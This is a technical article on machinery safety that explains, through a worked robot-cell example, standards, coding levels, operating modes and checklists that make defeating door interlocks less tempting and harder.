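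ISO 10218-1 also contains requirements for a manual high-speed mode, according to ANSI. A buyer should therefore check which manual modes a robot has and not assume that manual mode always limits speed to 250 millimetres per second.

Machine tools have lower speed limits than robots. In the setting mode of ISO 16090-1, a linear axis may move with the guard open at no more than two metres per minute (about 33 millimetres per second) or in steps of up to 10 millimetres. After a stop command, the spindle must come to rest within two revolutions, measured without a tool. The rules for tool changers suggest that the limits differ because of the risk of crushing or trapping someone. With an enabling device, a tool changer that can only strike a person may move at 15 metres per minute, the same as the robot limit. If it can crush or trap them, it must stay within two metres per minute or be able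 to stop within four millimetres. In the robot cell, the gripper can press a hand against the pallet, so the builder has reason to set a lower speed for the last few centimetres.

Some machines have no type-C standard to specify values for speed, force or energy, and the law may not specify them either. Quebec's rule on work in hazardous zones gives none, according to *Working Safely in the Hazardous Zones of Industrial Machines* from IRSST, the province's occupational safety research institute. IRSST therefore publishes a tool that lists values for designers and users to consider.

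With **hold-to-run control**, the robot moves only while the setter presses the button for that movement. If the setter looks away to pick up a spanner and lets go, the robot stops, whereas it would keep moving if the button only started the movement.

An **enabling device** is a hand-held switch that must stay in a set position for the machine to move. It only permits movement, so the setter holds it in one hand and presses a direction button with the other to start the movement.

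ISO's *Robotics*, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, refers to a separate standard for three-position enabling switches. These switches permit movement only in the middle position, so the robot stops if the setter either lets go or squeezes harder. Both responses are needed because a person who is startled or gets an electric shock may drop the control or clench it. According to IBF Solutions, the required result is a protective stop, again at performance level d by default.

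The functions of the enabling device and the hold-to-run button overlap. For machine tools, ISO 16090-1 lets the setter work without an enabling device if the hold-to-run control is reliable enough. Neither device protects a second person in the cell, who can stop the robot only by shouting to the setter or reaching an emergency stop.

The machine also needs to enter and leave setup mode safely. On a machining centre, the control system has to interrupt the working cycle before it releases the door. The builder of the robot cell uses the same sequence and requires the setter to shut the door and press reset before automatic running can start again.

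### Process observation, where few safeguards are possible

Setup mode does little for someone who must watch a real cut or weld at working speed. For machining centres, ISO 16090-1 includes an optional manual intervention mode (mode 3), which the maker may provide only if the task requires an open guard. Typical tasks are testing a program at higher speeds than setup allows and removing chips that would scratch the workpiece. An axis may move at up to five metres per minute, and the spindle must stop within five revolutions. The operator must hold an enabling device to start a program and keep it running.

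That requirement has long been disputed. The previous edition let manufacturers omit the enabling device in some cases. In a statement that BSI printed with the standard, the UK committee objected that omitting it for ergonomic reasons reduced protection even with other technical measures in place. The 2022 edition removed the exception, as the Bureau of Indian Standards explains in its foreword.

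Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, had gone further and argued that mode 3 as a whole did not satisfy the EU's Machinery Directive, partly because it did not make full use of the available technical solutions. KAN's *"Process observation" operating mode* defended the mode as a compromise that reduces the incentive to defeat safeguards, and pointed out that nobody had reported an accident in it. The lack of reported accidents is weak evidence without figures for how often people used the mode, and one of the article's two authors chaired the working group on machining centres. The defence still has some force, because in many workshops the alternative was a defeated door interlock with no speed limit.

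An enabling device can also be impractical. DGUV's *Prozessbeobachtung in der Fertigung* (2023), an information sheet on watching production processes, gives the example of robots that rebuild worn parts by welding on new metal. Someone occasionally has to watch the weld closely and correct the settings, and nobody can hold the switch in position for that long. On a machining centre, letting go mid-cut can ruin an expensive workpiece or damage the machine.

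For these cases, DGUV accepts a further mode called process observation, in which an automatic process runs for a time with the guard open and other protective measures in place. ISO 16090-1 states in a note that manufacturers may need such a mode but does not standardise it, because the processes vary too much. The manufacturer therefore has to decide on the protective measures.

An earlier edition, DGUV's *Prozessbeobachtung in der Fertigung* (2018), sets out nine criteria for the decision. The maker first checks whether the standard modes are sufficient, or whether a camera or a sensor that detects cutting sound transmitted through the machine would be enough. If not, the customer must give convincing reasons, such as castings that vary widely in size or cuts of a hundredth of a millimetre. DGUV insists that maker and customer discuss this in person and does not accept a form with ticked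 boxes as proof that they have.

Next the maker reduces the risk by technical means as far as possible. If the remaining risk is still too high, the customer has to reduce it further with trained staff, regular instruction, protective equipment and written rules at the machine. A customer who cannot do this is not allowed to have the mode. The maker records the reasons, the foreseeable misuse and the customer's duties in the operating instructions.

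KAN calls this reliance on workplace rules a weak point, because the rules protect workers only if managers follow them carefully and act against violations. It considers process observation a last resort and reports that users often ask for it too hastily, when a technical alternative would have let them work in the standard modes. KAN advises companies to settle the matter before buying the machine, because those that discover the need later have found it hard to devise a lawful solution.

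### When a special mode becomes the normal one

Suppose the builder of the robot cell had instead provided a mode in which the robot ran at full speed with the door open and without anyone holding an enabling device. A technician could use it to watch the gripper drop a box. The operators would soon notice that they could also clear jams and sweep the floor without stopping the robot, and one of them might select the mode at the start of every shift. They would be bypassing the interlock without needing a spare actuator, and an inspector who tested the door switch would find it working.

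The main danger of solving the problem with an operating mode is that operators may misuse the mode for regular production. DGUV's guide for manufacturers requires the designer to make such misuse difficult or impossible. The most dependable way is to make the mode useless for production. DGUV's 2023 sheet recommends limiting speeds and distances and switching off every movement that the task does not need, specifically to prevent continuous running with open doors. The 2018 edition also rules out automatic pallet changes and automatic tool changes, without which a machining centre can make few parts unattended. A note in ISO 16090-1 likewise states that the limited functions of mode 3 give operators a reason to return to automatic mode.

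In the robot cell, stacking a box takes eight seconds in automatic mode. If the gripper normally moves at two metres per second, the same path at 250 millimetres per second takes about eight times as long, or just over a minute. The operator would also have to hold the enabling device throughout. As a further safeguard, the builder stops the conveyor in setup mode so that no new boxes arrive.

These restrictions make the setter's work harder. Someone has to carry test boxes into the cell by hand, and a slow trial cannot show whether a box slips out of the gripper at full speed. For the final test, the setter has to leave the cell, shut the door and watch through the mesh. If the limits are so tight that the setter cannot do the job, the setter again has a reason to defeat the interlock. The builder should therefore try out the speed and the functions with a setter before finalising them.

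Access control is the other defence, and it is easier to undermine. DGUV's 2021 sheet mentions factories where people seldom or never take the mechanical key out of the mode selector, so anyone passing by can use it. Personal electronic keys can curb this because each one belongs to a named person, but they need more administration. If only day-shift workers have a key for setup mode, a technician who has to find a fault at night has no lawful way to watch the gripper, and defeating the interlock with a spare actuator becomes attractive again.

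Makers sometimes get requests for something simpler than a special operating mode, such as a discreet switch that lets trusted staff bypass the door interlock. Such a switch is just as convenient but lacks the special mode's protection. DGUV's 2023 sheet forbids any bypass without additional safety measures, including one operated by a hidden key switch.

### The robot cell rated again

The builder can now fill in the IFA matrix a second time. Setup mode is available for setup and fault finding, and every task is possible without defeating a safeguard. The assessor again imagines the machine without its safeguards, including the speed limit and the enabling device.

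| Task | Benefits before the changes | Benefits after the changes | Incentive before | Incentive after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic running | None | None | Low | Low |
| Jam clearing | Faster ++, easier + | Faster +, easier + | Present | Present |
| Setup | Not rated, because impossible without defeat | Faster +, less effort + | High | Present |
| Cleaning | Avoids interruption + | Avoids interruption + | Present | Present |
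| Fault finding | Better visibility ++, faster + | Better visibility +, faster + | Present | Present |

Jam clearing still gets a + for speed, because of the 15 seconds at the door, and a + for convenience, because the operator still has to press buttons. The rating is unchanged, although defeating the interlock would now save one minute a shift instead of 13.

Setup has changed most. The setter no longer has to defeat an interlock to do the job, but doing so would still let them finish sooner by running the machine at full speed, and they wouldn't have to hold the enabling device. Both benefits are slight because setup takes only a few minutes in an average shift.

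In setup mode, the technician who once spent a night looking for a loose cable can now stand beside the arm while extending it slowly. Some faults, such as a box that slips only at full speed, will not show up in this mode. A camera on the gripper would show most of these without anyone entering the guarded area, and it would be far less trouble than a process observation mode.

Cleaning still creates a small incentive to defeat the interlock. The builder could reduce it with a tray under the conveyor that catches the scraps and slides out through the fence.

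The overall result for the door falls from "high" to "present". Under the flowchart, the builder could argue that the changes have minimised the incentive and stop here. But fitting a spare actuator to the door switch takes about a minute, and the operator would save at least that much time in the first shift.

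## Making defeat harder when an incentive remains

There is still an incentive to defeat the interlock on the robot cell's door, so the builder moves to the fourth step of the flowchart and makes defeat harder.

Someone who wants to run the cell with its door open could push a spare actuator into the switch, unscrew the actuator from the door, take the switch off the frame or bridge its wires in the control cabinet. No single measure blocks all of these methods, so the designer has to judge which ones a worker at this machine is likely to try.

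### Keeping people away from the switch

To defeat the switch with a spare actuator or a piece of metal, a worker has to reach it while the door is open. The designer can prevent this by mounting the switch out of reach, shielding it or hiding it. DIN's *Sicherheit von Maschinen* (2025), the German version of the current standard, illustrates the first method with an interlock on a road-building machine.

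Whether a switch is out of reach depends on what someone could stand on nearby. The top of the cell's door frame is too high to reach from the floor, but not from a stack of empty pallets. IDEC's *Group safety standard ISO14119:2013*, a guide from a switch maker, therefore advises designers to check such measures on the machine at the customer's site.

A shield is typically a metal cover that leaves room for the door's actuator but not for a hand holding a loose one. The builder could also hide the switch inside a hollow post of the frame. Görnemann mentions hidden mounting for another reason, to protect mechanical switches from abrasive dust and chips. Hiding the switch is probably the weakest of the three defences against defeat, because people who use a door every day will eventually find its switch.

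All three measures can make maintenance harder. The basic rules that IDEC summarises require access to the switch for maintenance and function checks. If a technician needs an hour to reach a failed switch, bridging it becomes more attractive. A cover that comes off with a tool is a reasonable compromise.

### Fixing the switch and the actuator

Under the basic measures, loosening the switch or the actuator should require a tool, and IDEC explains that a coin or a nail file does not count as one. Ordinary screws meet this requirement, but anyone with a screwdriver can undo them, so they do not prevent foreseeable defeat.

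For machines where an incentive remains, the standard therefore includes "non-detachable" fixing among the additional measures. This is meant to prevent a worker from removing the part with ordinary tools and putting it back before an inspection. Pilz lists four methods: welding, bonding, bolting and capping. Bolting presumably means single-use screws, since an ordinary bolt comes out with a wrench, and capping means covering the screw heads.

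Designers have disagreed about what counts as non-detachable. According to Fortress Safety, the draft of the 2024 edition defined the term and ruled out security screws. Many security screws have an unusual head, such as a star with a pin in the middle, but anyone can buy matching bits. One-way screws, which a normal screwdriver can tighten but not loosen, can also be called security screws. A designer can avoid the disagreement by using rivets or welds, which must be destroyed to remove the part.

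### Coded actuators

Permanently fixing the actuator to the door keeps it there but does not prevent a worker from using a substitute. Coding limits what can serve as a substitute. For example, IDEC points out that a worker cannot operate a tongue switch with a ruler or a screwdriver.

ISO grades coded actuators by the number of different codes available:

| Coding level | Available codes |
|---|---|
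| Low | 1 to 9 |
| Medium | 10 to 1,000 |
| High | More than 1,000 |

According to Görnemann, the committee chose these limits after looking at real applications and consulting several manufacturers.

The number of codes determines how many doors one spare actuator can fit. Suppose a factory has 40 interlocked doors with low-level coding and all nine codes in use. At least five doors must share a code, because nine codes used on four doors each would cover only 36. A worker with a spare for one of those five doors can defeat the interlocks on all of them. In practice, one spare often fits more doors, because low-level coding includes switches with a single code. If the factory used those, one spare would fit all 40.

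Medium coding ranges from ten codes to 1,000. With ten, at least four of the 40 doors must share a code, which is little improvement. With 1,000 assigned at random, there is still a 55% chance that at least two of the doors share a code, but a given spare has only a one in 1,000 chance of fitting any particular other door, so an actuator that a worker borrows from the next machine will almost certainly not work.

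ISO's definitions count only the codes that the interlock evaluates. An RFID tag may carry one of billions of numbers, but if the switch accepts every tag of the same model, any spare tag of that model can be used to defeat it. Pilz makes this distinction in its own range, where "coded" switches have low or medium coding and only "fully coded" and "unique fully coded" switches rank as high.

A 2016 guide from INAIL, Italy's public insurer against workplace accidents, describes how an individually coded switch and tag can work (Di Donato, Tomassini and colleagues, *Il defeating di un dispositivo di interblocco associato ai ripari*). When the switch first receives power with the door closed, it sends a random code to the tag, which stores it. From then on, the switch turns on its safety outputs only when it reads that code. Coded magnets cannot reach medium or high coding for technical reasons,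 so non-contact interlocks with those coding levels generally use RFID.

Some of these devices allow a technician to pair a replacement tag. This is convenient after a breakage, but anyone who knows the pairing procedure could also pair a loose tag and leave it on the switch. A designer who chooses such a device should find out who can start the procedure and how often.

### Ways round a coded actuator

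The INAIL guide contains a photograph of a kit of assorted actuators, which Di Donato and colleagues say is often used to tamper with switches with low coding. High coding makes such a kit useless, but it doesn't help against a spare actuator with the right code.

How the actuator is fixed to the door matters at every coding level. A worker who can unscrew it and tape it to the switch can defeat the interlock, however many possible codes there are, because the door's own actuator always has the right code.

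A worker can also defeat an interlock by tampering with its wiring instead of its actuator. Di Donato and colleagues warn that an easily accessible connector may encourage this, and that how likely it is depends little on the coding level. Someone who unplugs the connector might feed the control system a false "closed" signal through the cable. A safety controller can detect some bridged wires by sending test pulses, but it would not detect a change to its own program by someone with the password.

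The guide sorts these actions into three groups. Tampering changes the inside of the device, for instance its software. Manipulation acts on the device from outside, for instance with adhesive tape, and is easy to detect in an inspection. Avoidance leaves the device untouched, as when an operator reaches the danger zone without opening the guard. Coding hinders only manipulation that requires a substitute actuator.

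### Checks by the control system

The designer can program the control system to detect a defeated interlock, instead of obstructing the worker. Di Donato and colleagues explain three ways to program this detection.

With status monitoring, the control system checks for an unusual sequence of signals during the machine's cycle. In the robot cell, one sensor registers each box as it enters the fence and another registers its arrival at the pick-up point. If a box arrives late and the door signal has stayed "closed", the box may have freed itself, or someone may have freed it with the interlock defeated. Because a single late box is weak evidence of defeat, the builder could program the cell to stop after three in a row and require the operator to open and close the door before it restarts.

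In cyclic testing, the control system requires someone to operate each interlock before the machine starts, even if nothing seems wrong, and permits the start only if every signal changes as expected. The test reveals broken switches and loose actuators that maintenance staff have forgotten to remove from a switch. However, a worker who knows about the test can take the loose actuator out beforehand and put it back afterwards.

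The 2013 edition had a similar provision, aimed at faults, for doors that people seldom open. Görnemann reports that the maximum interval between any necessary manual tests was a month or a year, depending on the reliability required. The standard recommended that the control system prompt the test and allow operation to resume only after the interlock had passed. The test would also expose an actuator left in the switch, though perhaps only after the machine had run unprotected for months.

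A third method is to fit a second interlock to the same door and compare the two signals. The second should have its own mounting and wiring, and preferably a different operating principle, so that a worker has to defeat each one in a different way. If a tongue switch reads "closed" while a magnetic switch reads "open", the machine stops.

Pilz offers a further check, in which a diagnostic system monitors the actuator's identity. This partly makes up for low coding, because the control system can detect a swapped actuator even if the switch accepts it.

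In the robot cell, status monitoring would stop the machine only after someone had worked inside with the interlock defeated, a drawback that shields and rivets do not share.

Electromagnetic guard locks need their own safeguard because someone who pulls hard enough can open the door without damaging anything. Görnemann explains that after a forced opening, the control system must delay the restart, for example by ten minutes, or remain in a fault state until someone repairs or replaces the lock. The delay is meant to match the time needed to repair a broken mechanical lock. Forcing the door to save a few seconds would stop production for ten minutes, so the rule reduces both the incentive and the opportunity to defeat the lock.

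### The measures for each type of interlock

The 2013 edition specified the additional measures for each interlock in a table. The version below is rearranged from the one Görnemann reproduces.

| Interlock | At least one of these | Mandatory | Recommended as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 (except hinge switches) and type 3 | Out of reach; shielded; hidden; status monitoring or cyclic testing; permanent fixing of switch and actuator | – | Second interlock with comparison of signals |
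| Type 1 hinge switches | – | Permanent fixing of switch and actuator | – |
| Types 2 and 4, low or medium coding | Out of reach; shielded; hidden; status monitoring or cyclic testing | Permanent fixing of actuator | Second interlock with comparison of signals |
| Types 2 and 4, high coding | – | Permanent fixing of actuator | – |
| Trapped-key systems, medium or high coding | – | Permanent fixing of switch and actuator | – |

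A designer using a highly coded switch only has to fix the actuator permanently, while one using a low-coded magnetic switch must also hide, shield, monitor or move the switch. Pilz gives the same advice for its own switches, except that its requirement for permanent attachment is not limited to the actuator.

According to notes to the table, the measures are minimum requirements, and the risk assessment can make more than one necessary. Di Donato and colleagues add that extra measures may be appropriate even with high coding. They also stress that high coding is only one way to comply. The alternatives take more work to set up but can be just as effective.

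The table has a new title in the 2024 edition. The 2013 title, as translated into Italian in the INAIL guide, referred only to additional measures against defeat. The new title, in DIN's German version, refers to additional measures for cases where a foreseeable incentive to defeat interlocks still exists. ISO also describes the table as "improved", so a designer who claims compliance with the current edition should work from the new table, not the 2013 version above.

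Two other changes affect how designers use the table. Trapped-key devices, now type 5, have their own subclause on additional measures. According to the flowchart's title in the DIN version, the integrator, the firm that assembles the machine or installation, is responsible for carrying out the required measures. This is sensible because a switch maker can supply a highly coded device but doesn't control how its tag is fixed to the door. A European amendment of June 2026 did not change the measures. IBF Solutions' *New edition of standards for safeguards* describes the amendment as editorial.

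### Control of trapped keys

In a trapped-key system, a duplicate key can be used to defeat the interlock, as a spare actuator can in other interlocks. If one key is locked in the power switch of a running machine and an identical one hangs in the workshop, a worker can open the door without stopping the machine. A master key, which opens several locks with different codes, poses the same risk.

The 2024 edition covers key retention and reproduction. Retention matters because the system can't protect anyone if a worker can pull the key out of the switch while the power is on. Fortress Safety's *Main changes in the ISO 14119 standard for interlocking devices* (2025) explains that the rules on coding and reproduction are meant to prevent two devices on a site from unintentionally sharing a key. Fortress, which sells these systems, engraves each key to match its lock and keeps a database of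 codes and their locations.

According to IBF Solutions, the designer of every trapped-key system also has to draw up a key transfer plan, which is a diagram of the locks and the order in which people operate them. It also says the operating instructions must describe the key coding, so that a customer who orders a replacement key or adds a machine can check which codes are already in use.

### Obstruction or removal of the motive

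A designer can order a highly coded switch from a catalogue in five minutes, but programming a quicker restart may take weeks. Critics of the standard's emphasis argue that designers therefore choose the switch and never ask why anyone would defeat it. Fortress Safety says that during the risk assessment, designers should eliminate the motivation to defeat the interlock, and that this may also raise productivity.

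The robot cell supports the second point. The box guides and quicker restart save 12 minutes a shift for an operator who always uses the door properly. A coded switch would not have saved any of that time or helped the setter. To get the setup done, someone would probably have bridged the wires in the cabinet, which is harder to spot than a loose actuator in the switch.

The wording of the standard only partly explains this. IDEC and Di Donato et al. both read the 2013 edition as putting removal of the incentive first, and the table's new title makes that order clearer. But a table of types and measures is much easier to apply and check than an instruction to redesign the work.

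Defenders of hardening reply that even a weak incentive leads to defeat when defeat is easy. DGUV's advice to make defeat harder from the start rests on this argument. An accident in the INAIL guide shows how little effort may be needed. On a production line for plastic blister packs, an operator wanted to clear a jam between the forming machine and the printer. The installer had put the guard's interlock in the wrong place, so lifting the guard slightly barely moved the actuator. The operator lifted the guard by its handle and reached in while the machine was running. Di Donato and colleagues call this the line of least resistance, which ISO 12100 lists among the foreseeable behaviours designers have to consider.

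The case supports the defenders less than it first appears to. The interlock was easy to defeat, but the operator also had a reason to defeat it, because clearing the jam properly meant stopping the machine by opening the interlocked guards. A correctly mounted switch might have prevented the accident, and so might a quicker way to clear jams. A highly coded actuator would have made no difference, because the operator never touched the switch.

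Rough arithmetic for the robot cell suggests how the two approaches work together. Suppose better fixing and coding increase the time needed to defeat the interlock from one minute to 30 minutes.

| | Saving per shift | Time to recover 1 minute of effort | Time to recover 30 minutes of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original cell | 13 minutes | First shift | Third shift |
| Redesigned cell | 1 minute | First shift | 30 shifts |

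With redesign alone, the operator recovers the time spent on a defeat on the first day. With hardening alone, the operator recovers nearly all of it that day. With both, the operator would have to spend half an hour defeating a device that shows the damage, and would need 30 shifts to recover that time. Workers don't make this calculation, and someone annoyed by a door may defeat its interlock for no measurable gain. The figures also leave out the setter. Still, they suggest that hardening works best once the designer has dealt with the larger incentives, which is the order in the flowchart.

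### The interlock for the robot cell

The builder replaces the tongue switch on the cell door with a type 4 interlock that has an individually coded RFID tag and a built-in guard lock.

The lock is necessary because the robot cannot stop quickly enough. It takes 1.2 seconds to stop from full speed with a box in the gripper. IBF Solutions gives 1,600 millimetres per second as one of the approach speeds in ISO 13855, the standard on the positioning of safeguards. At that speed a person covers 1.9 metres before the robot stops, and the standard can require further allowances. The robot's reach ends one metre from the door, and there is no room to move the fence. The lock releases only when the robot is at rest, and the six seconds already allowed for stopping include this wait.

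The builder chooses a lock with a spring-held bolt rather than an electromagnet, because an impatient operator could pull a magnetic lock open, and the ten-minute delay that followed would be a new irritation. The lock also has an escape release, an inside handle that opens it without a key, because someone could be inside when the door locks.

Soft recycled boxes shed fibres that can collect in the slot of a tongue switch, which is a reason to detect the door without contact. Di Donato and colleagues consider RFID interlocks well suited to dusty places and to doors that no longer line up exactly. Fewer false stops give operators one less reason to defeat the device. The builder also fits a separate door stop so that the door doesn't hit the interlock when someone slams it.

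Individual coding matters because the customer plans to buy more cells of the same design. With low-coded devices, an actuator from one cell would defeat the interlock on any other cell with the same code. Under the 2013 table, the builder could have used a cheaper magnetic switch with low coding, hidden it in the frame post and fixed its actuator permanently. The operators would eventually have found the switch and could then have defeated it with any matching spare actuator.

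A trapped-key interlock would be a poor choice for this door, though it might suit a hatch that people open twice a year. The operator would have to carry a key from the power switch to the door and back for every jam, four times a shift. That would lengthen the 15 seconds the builder has just worked to achieve.

The builder rivets both the tag and the switch in place. With high coding, the 2013 table required permanent fixing only for the actuator, here the tag, but a worker could unscrew the switch and hold it against the tag on the open door. The connector goes inside the frame post, behind a cover that comes off with a tool. The safety controller checks the door signal against the two box sensors, which requires only some programming because the sensors are already there.

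These choices make repairs harder. If the interlock fails at night, the technician has to drill out the rivets and fit a new switch with its own tag. Without a replacement on site, the technician will be under pressure to bridge the signal until morning. The customer should therefore keep a matched switch and tag on site, locked away and signed for, because a set left in a drawer beside the cell would be another uncontrolled spare.

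An electrician with access to the control cabinet could still defeat the interlock. The builder can lock the cabinet and protect the safety program with a password, but somebody at the customer's site needs the key and the password.

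## Checking the result at validation, purchase and in use

The builder can answer some questions about the redesigned robot cell in its own workshop, but others, such as whether the customer's boxes jam only four times a shift, can't be answered until the cell is in production.

### The manufacturer's checklist

DGUV's guide for manufacturers ends with a checklist of 43 questions that supplements the risk assessment. Each is answered "yes", "no" or "not applicable". The manufacturer has to consider whether a "no" calls for a measure, but the machine does not fail because of that answer. The English edition of June 2025 translates a German text of April 2019. It cites the 2013 edition of ISO 14119, so its "chapter 7" is clause 8 of the current standard.

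DGUV specifies the proof it expects for many questions, and the most useful proofs involve going to the machine. For example, someone undoes the screws on a few fixed panels to see whether the panels stay up without them, because people soon stop replacing screws that a panel doesn't need.

Applied to the robot cell, some of the questions might turn out as follows:

| Question | What the builder can show | Answer |
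|---|---|---|
| Did operators and maintenance staff help prepare the specification? | Minutes of a meeting with two operators, the setter and a technician | Yes |
| Are there safe ways to clear every foreseeable fault? | An analysis of what can go wrong, and a procedure in the manual for each fault | Yes, except for torn boxes |
| Can people clean and set up the cell without defeating a safeguard? | A demonstration at the machine | Yes |
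| Can work resume immediately after someone uses the door? | A timed restart | Yes, after 15 seconds |
| Does defeat take time or material? | A trial by a technician | Yes, about 30 minutes |
| Can staff keep the interlock working with little maintenance? | Nothing yet | Not known |

The form has no column for "not known", although the answer is often unknown for a new design. For example, DGUV says upkeep of a safeguard should fit into the machine's annual maintenance and take little time. The builder can only estimate whether a safeguard will meet this limit until the cell has run for a year among cardboard fibres.

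The original tongue switch would have failed the question about time and material, because DGUV does not count quick work with coins, wire or a replacement actuator as effort.

The builder also needs to recheck the rivets. If an interlock is likely to fail during the machine's life and staff will have to replace it quickly, DGUV considers non-detachable fixings unsuitable and recommends other measures. The cell's locking bolt will probably wear out eventually, so the builder times a replacement. A technician can drill out the rivets and fit a new set in 25 minutes, and the builder keeps the rivets. If it had taken three hours, a cover over ordinary bolts would have been the better choice.

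Any later change to the fence or the restart also calls for a new check for incentives, for instance with the IFA matrix.

### Delivery, service and reports from the field

DGUV forbids makers to deliver a machine with anything people need to defeat its interlocks, such as a spare actuator, key or code. This conflicts with the robot cell customer's need to have a replacement switch and tag available at night. The replacement tag does not work with the switch already on the door, so it is less risky than an ordinary spare, but an electrician could wire in the complete set and leave it permanently "closed". A builder that follows DGUV strictly would keep the set at its own service depot. If the depot is hours away, giving the set to a named person at the customer's site seems the lesser risk.

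Commissioning is also awkward because fitters work in a half-built machine and bypass safeguards that are not yet operational. DGUV requires special measures for this phase and does not allow them to carry over into normal operation. It also tells manufacturers to instruct their service staff not to defeat safeguards or recommend defeating them. If a manufacturer's technician tapes a tag to a switch to save ten minutes, the operators learn how to do it and that the manufacturer considers it acceptable.

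After maintenance, service staff should check that every safeguard is in place and working, including those they did not touch. DGUV suggests using a machine-specific checklist that the operator countersigns.

Service visits are also the maker's best chance to learn that interlocks are being defeated. In its 2021 advice, DGUV describes a vicious circle in which companies tolerate a defeated safeguard because nobody has been hurt, the maker hears no complaint, and the next machine has the same fault. To break this circle, a technician who finds a defeated interlock should restore the protection if possible, record the defeat in the service report, and tell both the operating company and the maker. The designer then has to act on the report. Technicians may hesitate to report a paying customer, so recording which task led to the defeat, but not who did it, probably helps.

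### What to ask before buying

A buyer can prevent many of these problems with a good specification. *Preventing the defeating of protective devices* (Otto, 2019), an IFA checklist of 26 questions for buyers and users, begins with the specification. It should cover normal operation, including the materials, the smallest and largest workpieces and the throughput, as well as setup, fault clearing, cleaning and maintenance. For the robot cell, the customer would write "recycled boxes, sometimes damp" rather than just "boxes".

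Otto wants a safety specialist, operators, setters and maintenance staff to help write the specification, review the maker's written response and choose the machine. Purchasing staff tend to look for the cheapest machine that meets the written requirements, as DGUV's guide points out, so a task missing from those requirements will not affect their choice. Some companies also limit safety reviews to expensive equipment. An article from ASSP, the American safety professionals' society, warns that a $50,000 threshold can let through a cheap but very dangerous machine without a review.

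The buyer of the robot cell could put these questions to the maker:

- Which tasks require someone inside the fence, and which operating mode is meant for each?
- How long does it take to get back to full production after someone opens the door?
- How often do boxes like ours jam in your existing cells, and may our operators visit one?
- How would our night shift replace a failed door switch?
- Will you tell us if other customers have problems with the same model?

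The last question comes from *Buying new machinery*, a guide by the British regulator, HSE. The maker should answer all the questions in writing, because a salesperson's spoken assurance is hard to check on delivery. The setter and the operators should then read the answers, since they are the people most likely to notice that the proposed setup mode has no way to open the gripper.

### Acceptance and refusal

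A CE mark does not guarantee that users will have no motive to defeat a machine's interlocks. HSE describes conformity marking as only a claim by the manufacturer, and half of the machines with defeated safeguards in the 2006 German study carried the CE mark.

For complex or custom-built machines, HSE advises buyers to arrange a trial run. To test for incentives to defeat the interlocks, the people who will do the work should carry out every task on the list, with the customer's own material, while someone times them. If boxes jam ten times in the trial shift instead of four, at 15 seconds each, the door takes up two and a half minutes of the operator's shift instead of one, and the builder should look at the box guides again. A demonstration by the builder's best technician with new boxes would not have revealed the extra jams.

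*Checkliste Maschineneinkauf*, the purchase checklist from the German food industry's accident insurer, BGN, has a space beside every "no" for the person who will deal with it and the deadline. Problems that a trial reveals can be recorded this way.

If nobody can do a necessary task without defeating a safeguard, the buyer should refuse the machine until the maker supplies a solution, such as an additional operating mode. DGUV advised in 2021 that an operating company cannot provide a safe workplace with such a machine. If the machine is already on site, HSE says "Don't use it" and tells the company to call the supplier.

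A buyer can accept a cell that leaves a slight incentive to defeat its interlocks, because almost every door delays its user by a few seconds. Intermediate cases are harder to decide, such as a restart that takes 50 seconds when the maker promised 15. The buyer might accept the cell on condition that the maker corrects this by a fixed date, and hold back part of the price. The buyer has much less leverage once the maker has been paid in full and production depends on the cell.

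### Looking for defeat in use

Otto assumes a machine life of 20 years or more, during which even a very minor obstruction may eventually lead someone to defeat the interlock. The user therefore has to keep checking the machine while it is in use.

Opening the door while the robot is running shows whether it stops, but will not reveal a spare actuator that someone removed before the inspection, or operators who run production in a special mode. An inspector should also look for drilled rivets, tape marks, a key left in the mode selector, and new wires in the control cabinet. Otto recommends locking away or destroying any spare actuators in the factory.

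The control system's records can also help show whether operators are using the door to clear jams. At four jams a shift, the door should open about 80 times in 20 shifts. If the box sensors have registered 80 late boxes but the door has opened only 15 times, operators are clearing jams some other way. They may have defeated the interlock, or may be pushing the boxes free through the mesh with a broom handle. In either case, the door is still too slow or the guides don't work.

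Asking people is quicker, provided they can answer safely. According to DGUV's 2021 advice, most people who work at a machine with a defeated interlock know about it, but few feel at greater risk. Operators may therefore mention a defeat casually to someone they trust but not think to report it.

When an inspector finds a defeated interlock, DGUV advises making the machine safe immediately and then finding out the reasons with the people involved, without assigning blame. AIChE's *One-third of all safety devices are disabled* (2020), a discussion sheet from the American chemical engineers' institute, suggests asking whether the company can modify the machine if there was a good reason for the bypass. The bypass should not stay in place in the meantime.

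If the cause is a missing operating mode, the company can ask the maker to retrofit one. A company that substantially modifies a machine can take on the maker's legal duties, but DGUV says adding a mode that lowers the risk does not normally count as such a modification. The operators then need training in the new mode. Only spot checks repeated over a long period can show whether they have stopped defeating the interlock.

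Otto's checklist includes two management questions that bear on whether operators will report a problem before they defeat an interlock. These are whether workers know whom to contact when they cannot do a job, and whether managers have clear instructions to prioritize reported incentives for defeating interlocks. If the operators at the robot cell report a slow restart in March and nothing has happened by June, they will probably not report the next problem.

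### A trial in four Quebec plants

In *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* (2020), Haghighi, Jocelyn and Chinniah tested a more systematic way to find incentives to bypass safeguards on machines in service. Five safety practitioners applied a spreadsheet to 18 machines and 37 activities in four Quebec plants. The plants made equipment, steel products, horticultural products and paper.

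The spreadsheet lists 72 possible incentives. *Understanding and preventing bypassing of safeguards on machinery* (Haghighi, 2020) compiles them from earlier literature, along with 82 preventive measures. The incentives fall into five groups: ergonomics, productivity, the machine or its safeguards, behaviour, and corporate climate. The IFA matrix omits many of them, including habit, bonuses, managers who tolerate defeat, and safeguards that are easy to disable.

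For each safeguard and activity, the practitioner states whether workers bypass the safeguard and rates each incentive 0, + or ++. The spreadsheet then calculates a "probability level":

| Level | Is the safeguard already bypassed? | Incentives |
|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | At least half of those identified are ++ |
| Significant | Yes | Fewer than half are ++ |
| Moderate | No | At least one + or ++ |
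| Low | No | None |

The two upper levels therefore record something that has already happened. One piece of favourable feedback was that the tool had rated actual cases of bypassing in the company "High". This is weak support, since the spreadsheet cannot rate such a case below "Significant".

Under the rule for the top level, finding more incentives can also lower the level. Suppose a practitioner finds three incentives to bypass a guard and rates two of them ++, which makes the level "High". If an operator then mentions two slight incentives, only two of the five are ++, and the level drops to "Significant". The list of incentives is probably more useful than the levels.

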